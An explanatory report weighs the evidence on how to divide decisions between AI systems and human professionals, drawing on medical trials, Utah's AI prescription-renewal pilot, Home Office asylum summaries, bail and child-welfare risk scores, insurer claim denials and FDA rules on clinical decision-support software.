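An invented example shows how giving AI the straightforward cases and physicians the difficult ones could be more accurate than leaving every case to either alone. The AI is right in 98 per cent of 700 straightforward cases and 71 per cent of 300 difficult ones. Physicians are right in 88 per cent of the straightforward cases and 78 per cent of the difficult ones.

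| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Physicians decide everything | 850 |
| AI decides everything | 899 |
| AI decides the 700 straightforward cases, physicians the 300 difficult ones | 920 |
| AI decides 700 cases picked at random, physicians the other 300 | about 884 |

The physicians are less accurate overall but still add 21 correct decisions, because they get the cases where they are better. An AI that is more accurate on average should therefore not automatically decide every case. But dividing cases between physicians and the AI does worse than the AI alone if the sorting is no better than chance, so a hospital that wants to divide cases has to test the sorting as well as the diagnosis.

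### What the 2024 studies found

Two studies from 2024 did much to start this argument. The first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by Goh and colleagues (2024), was a trial of 50 physicians, who scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it (interval 2 to 30).

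The physicians could use a model that diagnosed better than they did, but it barely improved their diagnoses. However, the model was tested alone on only six cases, so the interval is wide. The researchers also wrote the prompt for that test, while the physicians wrote their own prompts without any training.

The second study, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), was a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in medicine and many other fields. It compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. The pairs did worse by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39), although they did better than the humans alone. When the humans were better than the AI, the pairs did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the pairs did worse than the AI alone.

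Medical Economics reports that advocates of autonomous AI use this finding to argue that once AI is reliably better, a physician who checks it makes the results worse. The finding supports them, with two qualifications. First, comparing a pair with the better of its two members is a strict test, partly because random variation affects which member looks better in a given experiment. Second, humans and AI worked on the same task in nearly all of the experiments. Only three assigned them separate parts of it in advance, so the meta-analysis provides very little evidence about dividing cases between them.

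### Have newer trials changed the picture?

Physicians now gain more from AI than they did in the first Goh trial, but they still seldom outperform it. In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians five cases about choosing the next step in care rather than diagnosing the illness. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), and physicians using it took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, but the interval ran from 9 points worse to 7 points better.

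The 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues fits this pattern, since physicians scored slightly lower than the AI alone whether they saw its opinion first or second. In the Madrid simulation, the physicians had talked to the simulated patients themselves, but their first diagnosis was right less often than the AI's suggestion on their screens.

For diagnosis from a written or simulated case, nobody has shown that a physician's final word improves on a good model's answer. A hospital without AI would probably still gain from giving it to physicians. The trials are less informative about treatment, where scoring depends on what an expert panel considers good care. They also tested models that newer ones have surpassed. Better models could widen the gap between AI alone and physicians using AI, or narrow it by leading physicians to accept more of the advice.

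A much larger body of research is less useful here than its size suggests. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Positive results for the human-AI team were reported in 121 of them (86 per cent), but "positive" could mean more accurate, faster or better liked by staff. Strong and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an estimate of how well such teams work.

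Of the 88 studies of diagnosis, 67 compared the team with clinicians alone, and 36 of those also reported how the AI did by itself. Without the AI's own results, a study can show that AI helps physicians, but not that physicians improve on what the AI does alone. Among 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four measured patient outcomes. The review also found that studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them.

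### Dividing mammograms by risk

The best evidence on dividing cases comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to a process in which an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk images the AI also marked suspicious areas.

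In 2025, the researchers reported the cancers found at screening. In 2026, they added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next screening round. Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram but missed, and others grew afterwards.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
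| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, found 29 per cent more cancers and called back only slightly more women. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The result still met the trial's standard, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, and only further follow-up can show whether the women live longer.

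A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the result doesn't support removing the professional. The AI had considerable authority in practice, because a low score meant there was no second reader, but it never cleared anyone by itself. The trial also introduced the sorting and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Letting the AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms alone, as Rajpurkar and Topol suggest for normal scans, would need its own trial.

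### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further and authorised an AI system to make a decision by itself. Since January 2026, people in the state have been able to ask Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew a prescription for a $4 fee. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months.

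The system may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs and excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. A low risk of abuse is one of the criteria for the list, but drugs that meet it can still cause harm. The list includes vitamin E and melatonin, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms and can also cause them.

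A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy.

A case can reach a physician in three ways. The system refers it if the answers conflict or suggest a complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can query it.

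Physician review is meant to shrink in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the check comes afterwards, and from then on the company reviews 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first two thresholds as applying to each group of medicines, a stricter rule. On Liu and Liu's scale, the system starts at A2, where a person releases each order, and moves to A3 when checks move to after release.

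### What has the pilot shown so far?

About three months into the pilot, Utah reported that it had heard of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). For the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information first (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). They also thought that 31 per cent of the cases the AI had escalated did not need escalation.

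The AI would have renewed about 72 of every 100 requests, including six or seven that a physician wanted more information about. Those six or seven renewals were not necessarily wrong. If the AI escalated the other 28 requests, about nine of those escalations were unnecessary. The reviewers worked with Doctronic and saw the AI's recommendation, so their agreement may partly reflect automation bias.

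Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 renewals, two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI about safety, but we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many renewals were reviewed. Doctronic claims 97 per cent agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state.

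Most of these results probably describe the system under supervision. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that full automation was expected soon. The pilot has therefore shown that an AI can prepare renewals that physicians usually approve, but it has shown much less about what happens when nobody checks them first.

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the design. It argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Jaiswal and colleagues, in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article summarised by Nonalgorithmic, object that some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, need blood tests to be used safely, and the public documents do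 not show that the system can see the results. Patients can tell the system whether they have had the test, but a patient who says yes without knowing that the result was abnormal would not trigger an escalation.

The state replied in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that ordinary renewals and urgent care also often go ahead without the full record. This comparison is fair, since a clinician who renews a drug with one click has not reassessed the patient either. But it shows only that the present system has the same gap. Nobody has yet compared how often the AI and clinicians renew drugs they should not.

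Meanwhile, Utah is expanding the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a second renewal pilot that sends a case to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. In October the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

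### Written cases and real patients

The comparisons that favour AI alone come mostly from written cases, for which somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. A model that scores 92 per cent on such a summary has not been tested on that work. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite research in which language models did well at naming a final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities when information was incomplete, as it usually is at the start of a consultation.

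Written cases also handicap physicians, because they can't use what they would notice at the bedside. The Boston study of AMIE partly answers this objection. AMIE's diagnoses were about as good as the clinicians' when real patients typed their own histories, although a physician was watching. The objection is a good reason to doubt the size of the AI's lead on written cases, but it doesn't show that physicians would be more accurate in practice.

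### Rare but severe errors

Average accuracy counts all errors equally, and a system with fewer errors could still make worse ones. Toma and Yusupov describe a test in which five leading models from 2025 read the same brain scan. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for bleeding in the brain, which needs fundamentally different treatment, and placed it on the wrong side. One scan can't show how often this happens, and physicians also make severe errors, so we have to compare how often each makes them.

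Those rates are hard to measure because the events are rare. If reviewers find no severe errors in n cases, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. If they found none in Utah's first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals. After 1,250 patients without a severe error, the limit would fall to 240 in every 100,000. These limits hold only if reviewers recognise every severe error and later patients resemble the early ones.

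Defenders of full approval would say that this is why a physician should check each case. The reply is that review takes time and can spoil correct output, as when physicians' edits to g-AMIE's drafts made the diagnosis worse more often than they made it better. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and s the share of its correct outputs that they spoil. If an error that reviewers correct is on average k times as harmful as one they introduce, review reduces total harm when

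e > s / (s + c × k)

Suppose reviewers correct 60 per cent of errors and spoil 2 per cent of correct outputs.

| Situation | Review reduces harm if the AI's error rate is above |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of error are equally harmful (k = 1) | 3.2% |
| Reviewers correct only 30 per cent of errors (k = 1) | 6.3% |
| Reviewers spoil only 0.5 per cent of correct outputs (k = 1) | 0.8% |
| Corrected errors are ten times as harmful (k = 10) | 0.3% |

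If a reviewer's errors are as harmful as the ones they catch, an AI that is wrong in 2 per cent of cases does better without the reviewer. If the reviewer mainly catches disastrous errors and introduces only small ones, the same AI does better with review. Advocates of autonomous AI and defenders of full approval could therefore both be right about different tasks, and studies that report only overall accuracy don't show which tasks need a reviewer. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time, which could go to another patient.

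Toma and Yusupov raise a different risk for case division. If AI takes the common, simple cases, clinicians see only the hardest ones and may lose the skills that routine work maintains. Their performance on difficult cases would then fall below the figure that justified the division. The colonoscopy studies make this plausible but don't prove it. A department could guard against it by also sending clinicians some routine cases.

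### Can patients consent?

A patient may reasonably want a person to decide, even if the decision is somewhat less accurate. Utah addresses this by requiring users to acknowledge that they are dealing with an AI before they can continue, and by letting them ask for a physician.

That choice means less to people with few alternatives. Doctronic noted in its proposal to the state that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Someone who can't get an appointment may accept an automated renewal to avoid running out of medicine. Consent also depends on knowing what the system can't see. A patient who wrongly assumes that it has read the latest blood tests hasn't agreed to a renewal made without them.

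Patients in hospitals and screening programmes usually don't choose how staff divide the work, and few are asked whether they want one radiologist or two. Consent matters more when the decision depends on the patient's values, as with the treatment threshold, than when the question is whether a bone is broken. It can also favour the AI, since a patient could object to a less accurate human having the power to overrule a system shown to be safer at the task.

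### What evidence would justify a change?

A hospital could begin with a silent trial, in which the AI judges every case but nobody sees its answers. Comparing the AI's and the clinicians' decisions with what later happened to the patients would show how often each was wrong, how severe the errors were and whether they occurred in the same cases. If the errors differ enough, the hospital could justify moving from full approval to dual judgement, provided somebody is available to deal with the disagreements.

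Before moving from dual judgement to case division, a hospital needs evidence about the cases the AI would decide alone. In a randomised trial, the AI alone should do at least as well on those cases as the AI and the professional together, with severe errors counted separately. Before the trial, the hospital would have to set the rule for sorting cases and the acceptable rate of severe errors. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 cases with no severe errors, or about 4,700 with one.

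The standard can reasonably be lower where mistakes are easy to reverse. On the oncology panel, Indurlal accepted letting AI act alone on tasks such as creating a patient's chart from a fax, because staff can correct a duplicate chart. Samyukta Mullangi of OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI reference tool for physicians, would also consider it for daily check-ins that clinics lack the staff to do, and for dose adjustments that follow a set protocol. A missed check-in can be made up the next day. A dose adjustment is more like the blood thinner case than the fax case, so it would need much stronger evidence.

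Utah's agreement lists sensible measures, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human. But its review plan bases the move from one phase to the next on the number of patients and sets no minimum score for the system. A better test would randomly assign eligible requests to the AI or to ordinary renewal by a clinician, then compare unsafe renewals, missed doses and emergency visits. Separate results for blood thinners and vitamins would let the state automate renewals for one without the other.

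The AI's permission to decide should also be revocable. Once the AI decides alone, nobody sees the cases it misses, so the hospital has to keep sending a random sample of cases to professionals who don't know the AI's answer. If severe errors in that sample exceed the limit, or an update changes the model, the affected cases should go back to a professional until the system passes the test again.

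## How does the division of work hold up in asylum, court, child welfare and insurance decisions?

A hospital can judge how well its AI system decides by looking at what later happened to the patients, but many other institutions have no such check. An immigration department seldom learns what became of somebody it sent home, and an insurer that refuses to pay for a scan may never find out what the scan would have shown. Officials in these fields also use tools that prepare cases or give advice, usually with the assurance that a human makes the decision.

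### Summaries of asylum interviews

Caseworkers at the Home office, the British interior ministry, decide asylum claims. They have to judge whether a claimant's account is credible and whether the person would be in danger if returned. Much of the evidence is in the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to condense that transcript. It makes no recommendations, so it is a preparatory tool. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) called it an aid that caseworkers cannot use to decide a claim.

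The Home Office tested the tool in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers who had summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes less on average reviewing transcripts, a reduction of 32 per cent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Specialists had checked every summary beforehand and withdrawn 9 per cent because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Only 26 users answered a survey. Of these, 77 per cent said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but 23 per cent (six caseworkers) were not fully confident in the information.

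Assessors also reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and found similar proportions sound. This is less reassuring than it seems, because specialists had rejected 9 per cent of the summaries before caseworkers could see them, so the pilot tested only decisions made with screened summaries. The pilot was also small. Even if the assessors had reviewed all 429 logged cases, chance could have hidden a difference of around ten percentage points in the share of sound decisions. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision, but people are poor judges of what influences their decisions.

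Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved came out of the time spent on the transcript, and argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces reading the transcript. That is probably too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a claim can read the details faster, and 49 minutes still allows about a minute a page for a 50-page transcript. But the pilot summaries did not cite the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a statement had to search for its source.

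### The asylum tool after its rollout

All asylum caseworkers have had the summarisation tool since April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October, draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but most of its figures come from the Home Office.

Specialists no longer check every summary before a caseworker sees it. Between April and July they checked 203, or about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases, and 45 (22 per cent) failed. They then rechecked 56 summaries that had failed or raised a query, and 30 failed again. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the campaigners treat these results as failure rates of 22 and 15 per cent, both well above the pilot's 9 per cent.

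If the second review was final, 15 per cent is the better estimate. With a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 10 to 20 per cent. The marking scheme also differs from the pilot's. In a reply that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office says a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score on that alone cannot fail it. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary, so the newer figures may not count as failures some summaries that the pilot would have rejected.

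Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, and they sent seven reports in four months. If even 10 per cent of 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers could have reported 7,000. They may have noticed many of these and corrected for them without reporting them, or they may not have noticed.

The time savings have not shown up in the department's output either. Open Rights Group calculates that the department has made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month since April than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision has been 29 per cent longer. Staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain both changes, so these figures don't show that the tool slowed the work.

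Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary. Anna Turley, the minister responsible, confirmed in August that they "are not specifically told AI has been used". *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, concluded in March that the Home Office's use of the tools is likely to be unlawful. One concern is that claimants cannot correct mistakes in a summary of their personal data. The opinion could help claimants bring a challenge, but it is not a court ruling.

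The official inspector of borders and immigration may also investigate the Home Office's asylum tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation.

In a related tribunal case from July 2026, the Home Office had refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing an official policy note on Morocco from July 2021. An Upper Tribunal judge found that no such note seems ever to have existed. According to the ruling, as quoted by The Law Platform, the refusal letter had "hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", but nobody has established that AI wrote it or that the summarisation tool was involved. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), a report on the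 Moroccan news site Bladi.net, adds that the judge at the woman's first appeal had also relied on the note. Two officials with the authority to reject the reference therefore accepted it, and the first judge cannot have read the document.

### A risk score for judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused person can go home until trial and on what terms. One option is cash bail, a sum the person deposits to be released. The hearing may last only a few minutes, and the judge works from the police account, the person's record and the lawyers' arguments. Some courts add a risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The score comes with a recommendation to the judge, so the tool is advisory.

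Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report on a randomised trial of such a score. The judge received the score in only some cases but made the final decision in all of them. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), identifies the score as the Public Safety Assessment.

Bail decisions are hard to grade because when a judge imposes bail on someone who then turns up for trial, nobody can tell whether that person would have turned up anyway. Ben-Michael and Imai therefore assess each decision by what would have happened without bail. A judge errs by imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or by releasing someone without bail who then gets into trouble.

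Nobody can count the first kind of error directly, but randomisation gets around this. The number of people who received needless bail equals everyone who would have stayed out of trouble minus those whom the judge released without bail and who did. Because chance determined which cases came with a score, the first of these numbers should be about the same in both groups, and it cancels out in the comparison. That leaves

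change in errors = change in releases that went badly − change in releases that went well

Suppose, as an invented example, that each group has 1,000 people.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, stayed out of trouble | 560 | 580 |
| Released without bail, got into trouble | 140 | 140 |
| Bail imposed | 300 | 280 |

The score has prevented 20 errors (0 − 20 = −20). If 800 people in each group would have stayed out of trouble, needless bail fell from 240 cases to 220. If 700 would have, it fell from 140 to 120, which is also a difference of 20. The method assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision. This version also counts both kinds of error equally, although a night in jail and a new crime are not equally bad.

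In the real trial, the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone, or on a language model alone, would have been less accurate than the judge's. In the written medical cases, by contrast, AI alone usually did better than physicians. Like the physicians who treated bleeding in the gut, the judge may have known things that the score did not capture. But the comparison with an algorithm alone is less certain, because nobody saw how the people on whom the judge imposed bail would have behaved without it, and under the algorithm some of them would have been released. The language model is also at least a generation out of date.

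*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also finds that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how judges respond to them. A judge who seldom changes a decision because of a score gets little benefit from correct scores and little harm from wrong ones.

### Wrong scores in child welfare

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect and decide whether the county should investigate each one. A program estimates each child's risk of being reported again and of being placed in a home away from the family. The worker sees the highest risk score for any child in the report, along with the family's records and the caller's account.

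If a child's score for removal from home is 18 or more out of 20, the program labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

After the county introduced the program, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some information about families' past contact with child welfare services, so it showed workers some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) worked out what the program should have shown and compared both sets of scores with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

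The workers could do this because the fault had affected the scores but not the records. A worker might see a low score for a family but find several earlier investigations in its file. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, credits both this access to correct information and the workers' freedom to act on it. It says they sent some reports for investigation despite low scores, based on their experience and other information.

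Another possible explanation is that the workers were ignoring the program. Someone who never looked at the scores would also disagree more often with the wrong ones, if their own judgement was reasonably good. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers' decisions changed after the program came into use, so it had some influence.

People can follow a bad recommendation even when they have access to the evidence. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay every recording, but they still gave up correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Call workers may have done better because they made these decisions every day, or because a list of past investigations is easier to check than a faint murmur. Nobody has tested which mattered. The call-worker study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the program should have calculated, but even a correctly calculated score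 can overstate or understate the danger to a child.

### Insurance denials signed in seconds

An American health insurer can refuse to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary, but many states require a medical director, a physician who works for the insurer, to review the patient's file first. In 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna had built a system, called PxDx, that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the file.

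According to company documents, Cigna's doctors used an automated review system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* reports that a former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds.

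The doctors had full formal authority over these denials but almost no effective authority, because they spent 1.2 seconds on each claim and the company's rules made the decisions. Their signatures would place the system at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, but in practice it operated at A3.

The documents show how quickly the doctors worked, but not how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna says it uses the technology to check the codes that describe a diagnosis or treatment on a claim. If a claim has the wrong code, a doctor may add little by reading the whole file. But then the decision is clerical, and a doctor's signature gives the patient the false impression that someone has considered their medical needs.

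The rest is mostly allegation. In a 2023 California class action, two Cigna health plan members allege that the company broke state rules by failing to give claims a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. A US House committee also asked Cigna for documents that year.

A similar case against another insurer shows how slowly such disputes move. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the plaintiffs object to the company's use of an algorithm called nH Predict in denying care. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that by September 2026 the suit had survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information. The case can continue, but the plaintiffs have not proved it, and the 90 per cent error rate that social media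 posts attribute to the algorithm is still an allegation.

### How do these decisions compare with medical ones?

Three differences affect how far the medical evidence applies to these decisions: whether the decision-maker sees the person affected, whether anyone learns the right answer, and whether the affected person can contest the result.

| Decision | Does the decider see the person? | Does the right answer become known? | Can the person contest it? |
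|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | Usually | Often, through tests and follow-up | Yes, often before treatment starts |
| Asylum claim | Sometimes, at the interview | Rarely | Yes, by appeal, but without seeing the AI summary |
| Bail | Usually, but briefly | Only for people released without bail | Yes, in court |
| Report about a child | No, the worker hears from the caller | Partly, through later reports and removals | Hardly at this stage |
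| Insurance claim | No | Seldom, unless someone appeals | Yes, but few people do |

A physician at the bedside can notice that a summary doesn't fit the patient. An asylum caseworker who did not conduct the interview can only compare the summary with the transcript, and a doctor at an insurer has only a file. The closest medical evidence for these decisions therefore comes from physicians who also worked from text alone, such as those who reviewed g-AMIE's interviews or answered patients' messages from AI drafts, and who missed many errors.

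It is much harder to find out whether a decision was right in asylum cases than in medicine, though even in the Boston study of AMIE, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for about half of the patients. If the Home Office grants a claim, nobody learns whether the person would have been harmed at home. If it refuses, it rarely follows up on what happens to the person. A successful appeal shows that a tribunal disagreed with the refusal, but not necessarily that the refusal was wrong.

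Caseworkers can check a summary against the transcript even when they can't verify the claim itself. The Home Office could plant errors in some summaries and measure how many of those summaries its caseworkers catch. It could also give summaries to a random half of caseworkers and compare how many claims each half refuses. This comparison would show whether the summaries change decisions, but not whether they improve them.

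Appeals reveal little about how many of an insurer's denials are wrong. According to ProPublica, the House committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans mostly for people over 65, appealed about one in five denials of advance approval for treatment (not PxDx denials), and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned about 16 per cent of all the denials (0.20 × 0.80) and left about 4 per cent in place. Nobody appealed the other 80 per cent. If an appeal always gives the right answer, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 16 to 96 per cent. It is probably somewhere in between, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

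In other parts of the market, appeals are much rarer. Federal data cited by PBS News Hour show more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them. At that rate, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have led to about 600 appeals. The right to contest a decision is therefore a poor substitute for a proper review beforehand.

The division of work holds up even less well when people don't know what to contest. A patient can tell the doctor that a drug list is out of date, but an asylum claimant who doesn't know that a summary exists cannot point out that it left out an arrest. Appeals also tend to correct errors in only one direction. A family may object to an investigation it considers unjustified, but a child is unlikely to appeal when a call worker wrongly closes their case.

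## How do laws separate preparation from decision, and who is liable?

Appeals come only after a decision, but lawmakers have also tried to set limits in advance by defining which software a regulator must check and which decisions a person must make. These definitions differ from law to law, so a product that one law doesn't cover can fall under another.

Two products show the differences. A summariser, which condenses a file for the professional who will decide, is a preparatory tool. A ranker, which lists that professional's options with the best first, is an advisory tool. Neither can carry out a decision. None of these laws divides preparatory from advisory tools in exactly this way.

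### Which clinical software do American device rules exempt?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but it tells developers what to expect. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these conditions:

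- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as heart-monitoring leads.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

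The first two conditions concern the program's input data. A program that reads a radiologist's written report can be exempt, but one that reads the scan itself can't, even if it only measures a lump. A program can also be exempt if it uses a single blood glucose result, which counts as medical information, but not if it uses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor, which counts as a pattern.

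The third condition separates recommending from directing. The FDA accepts reminders, patient summaries, lists of treatments and prioritised lists if the developer does not intend them to replace the professional's judgement. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a list of possible diagnoses shown to patients, as AMIE did in Boston, would not qualify.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs and how they built and tested it. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for the professional. In one of the agency's examples, a ranked list of depression treatments based on clinical studies fails the condition because the clinician can't get the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. If the developer supplied both, the same list could be exempt.

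A summariser that works from written records will usually meet the first three conditions, since the FDA lists patient summaries among its examples. Links to the original notes, like those in the heart-failure experiment by Verma and colleagues, would help it meet the fourth.

The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that uses a patient's symptoms to rank diagnostic tests. But software that ranks possibilities for the 58-year-old man with chest pain would almost certainly count as a device. Another FDA example is software that uses written heart-tracing results and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. It isn't exempt because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Replacing the single diagnosis with a list would fix only the first problem.

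### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Lawyers have interpreted the changes differently. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the most important change "a bit confusing", while an article in the National Law Review (2026) describes the agency as loosening positions it had defended a year earlier. Comparing the new text with the 2022 version it replaced, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, resolves most of the disagreement.

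| | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third condition | Still fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Time-critical decision | Fails the third and fourth conditions | Fails the fourth condition |
| Automation bias | A reason to regulate both single outputs and urgent uses | A reason to regulate urgent uses |

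The first change has the largest practical effect. In 2022 the FDA treated even a risk score as a specific output that failed the third condition. It now says it won't enforce the rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from details such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It will still enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

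This is *enforcement discretion*, meaning the FDA chooses not to apply requirements it could apply. It gives developers less security than an exemption, because the agency can change its policy without a new law.

The new policy is also partly circular, because somebody has to judge that the alternatives are "highly improbable" before the software may present only one diagnosis. If a program wrongly rules out a torn aorta, it will present a heart attack as the only reasonable diagnosis, and the physician will not see the alternative when it matters most. Another FDA example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, although physicians can often choose between several.

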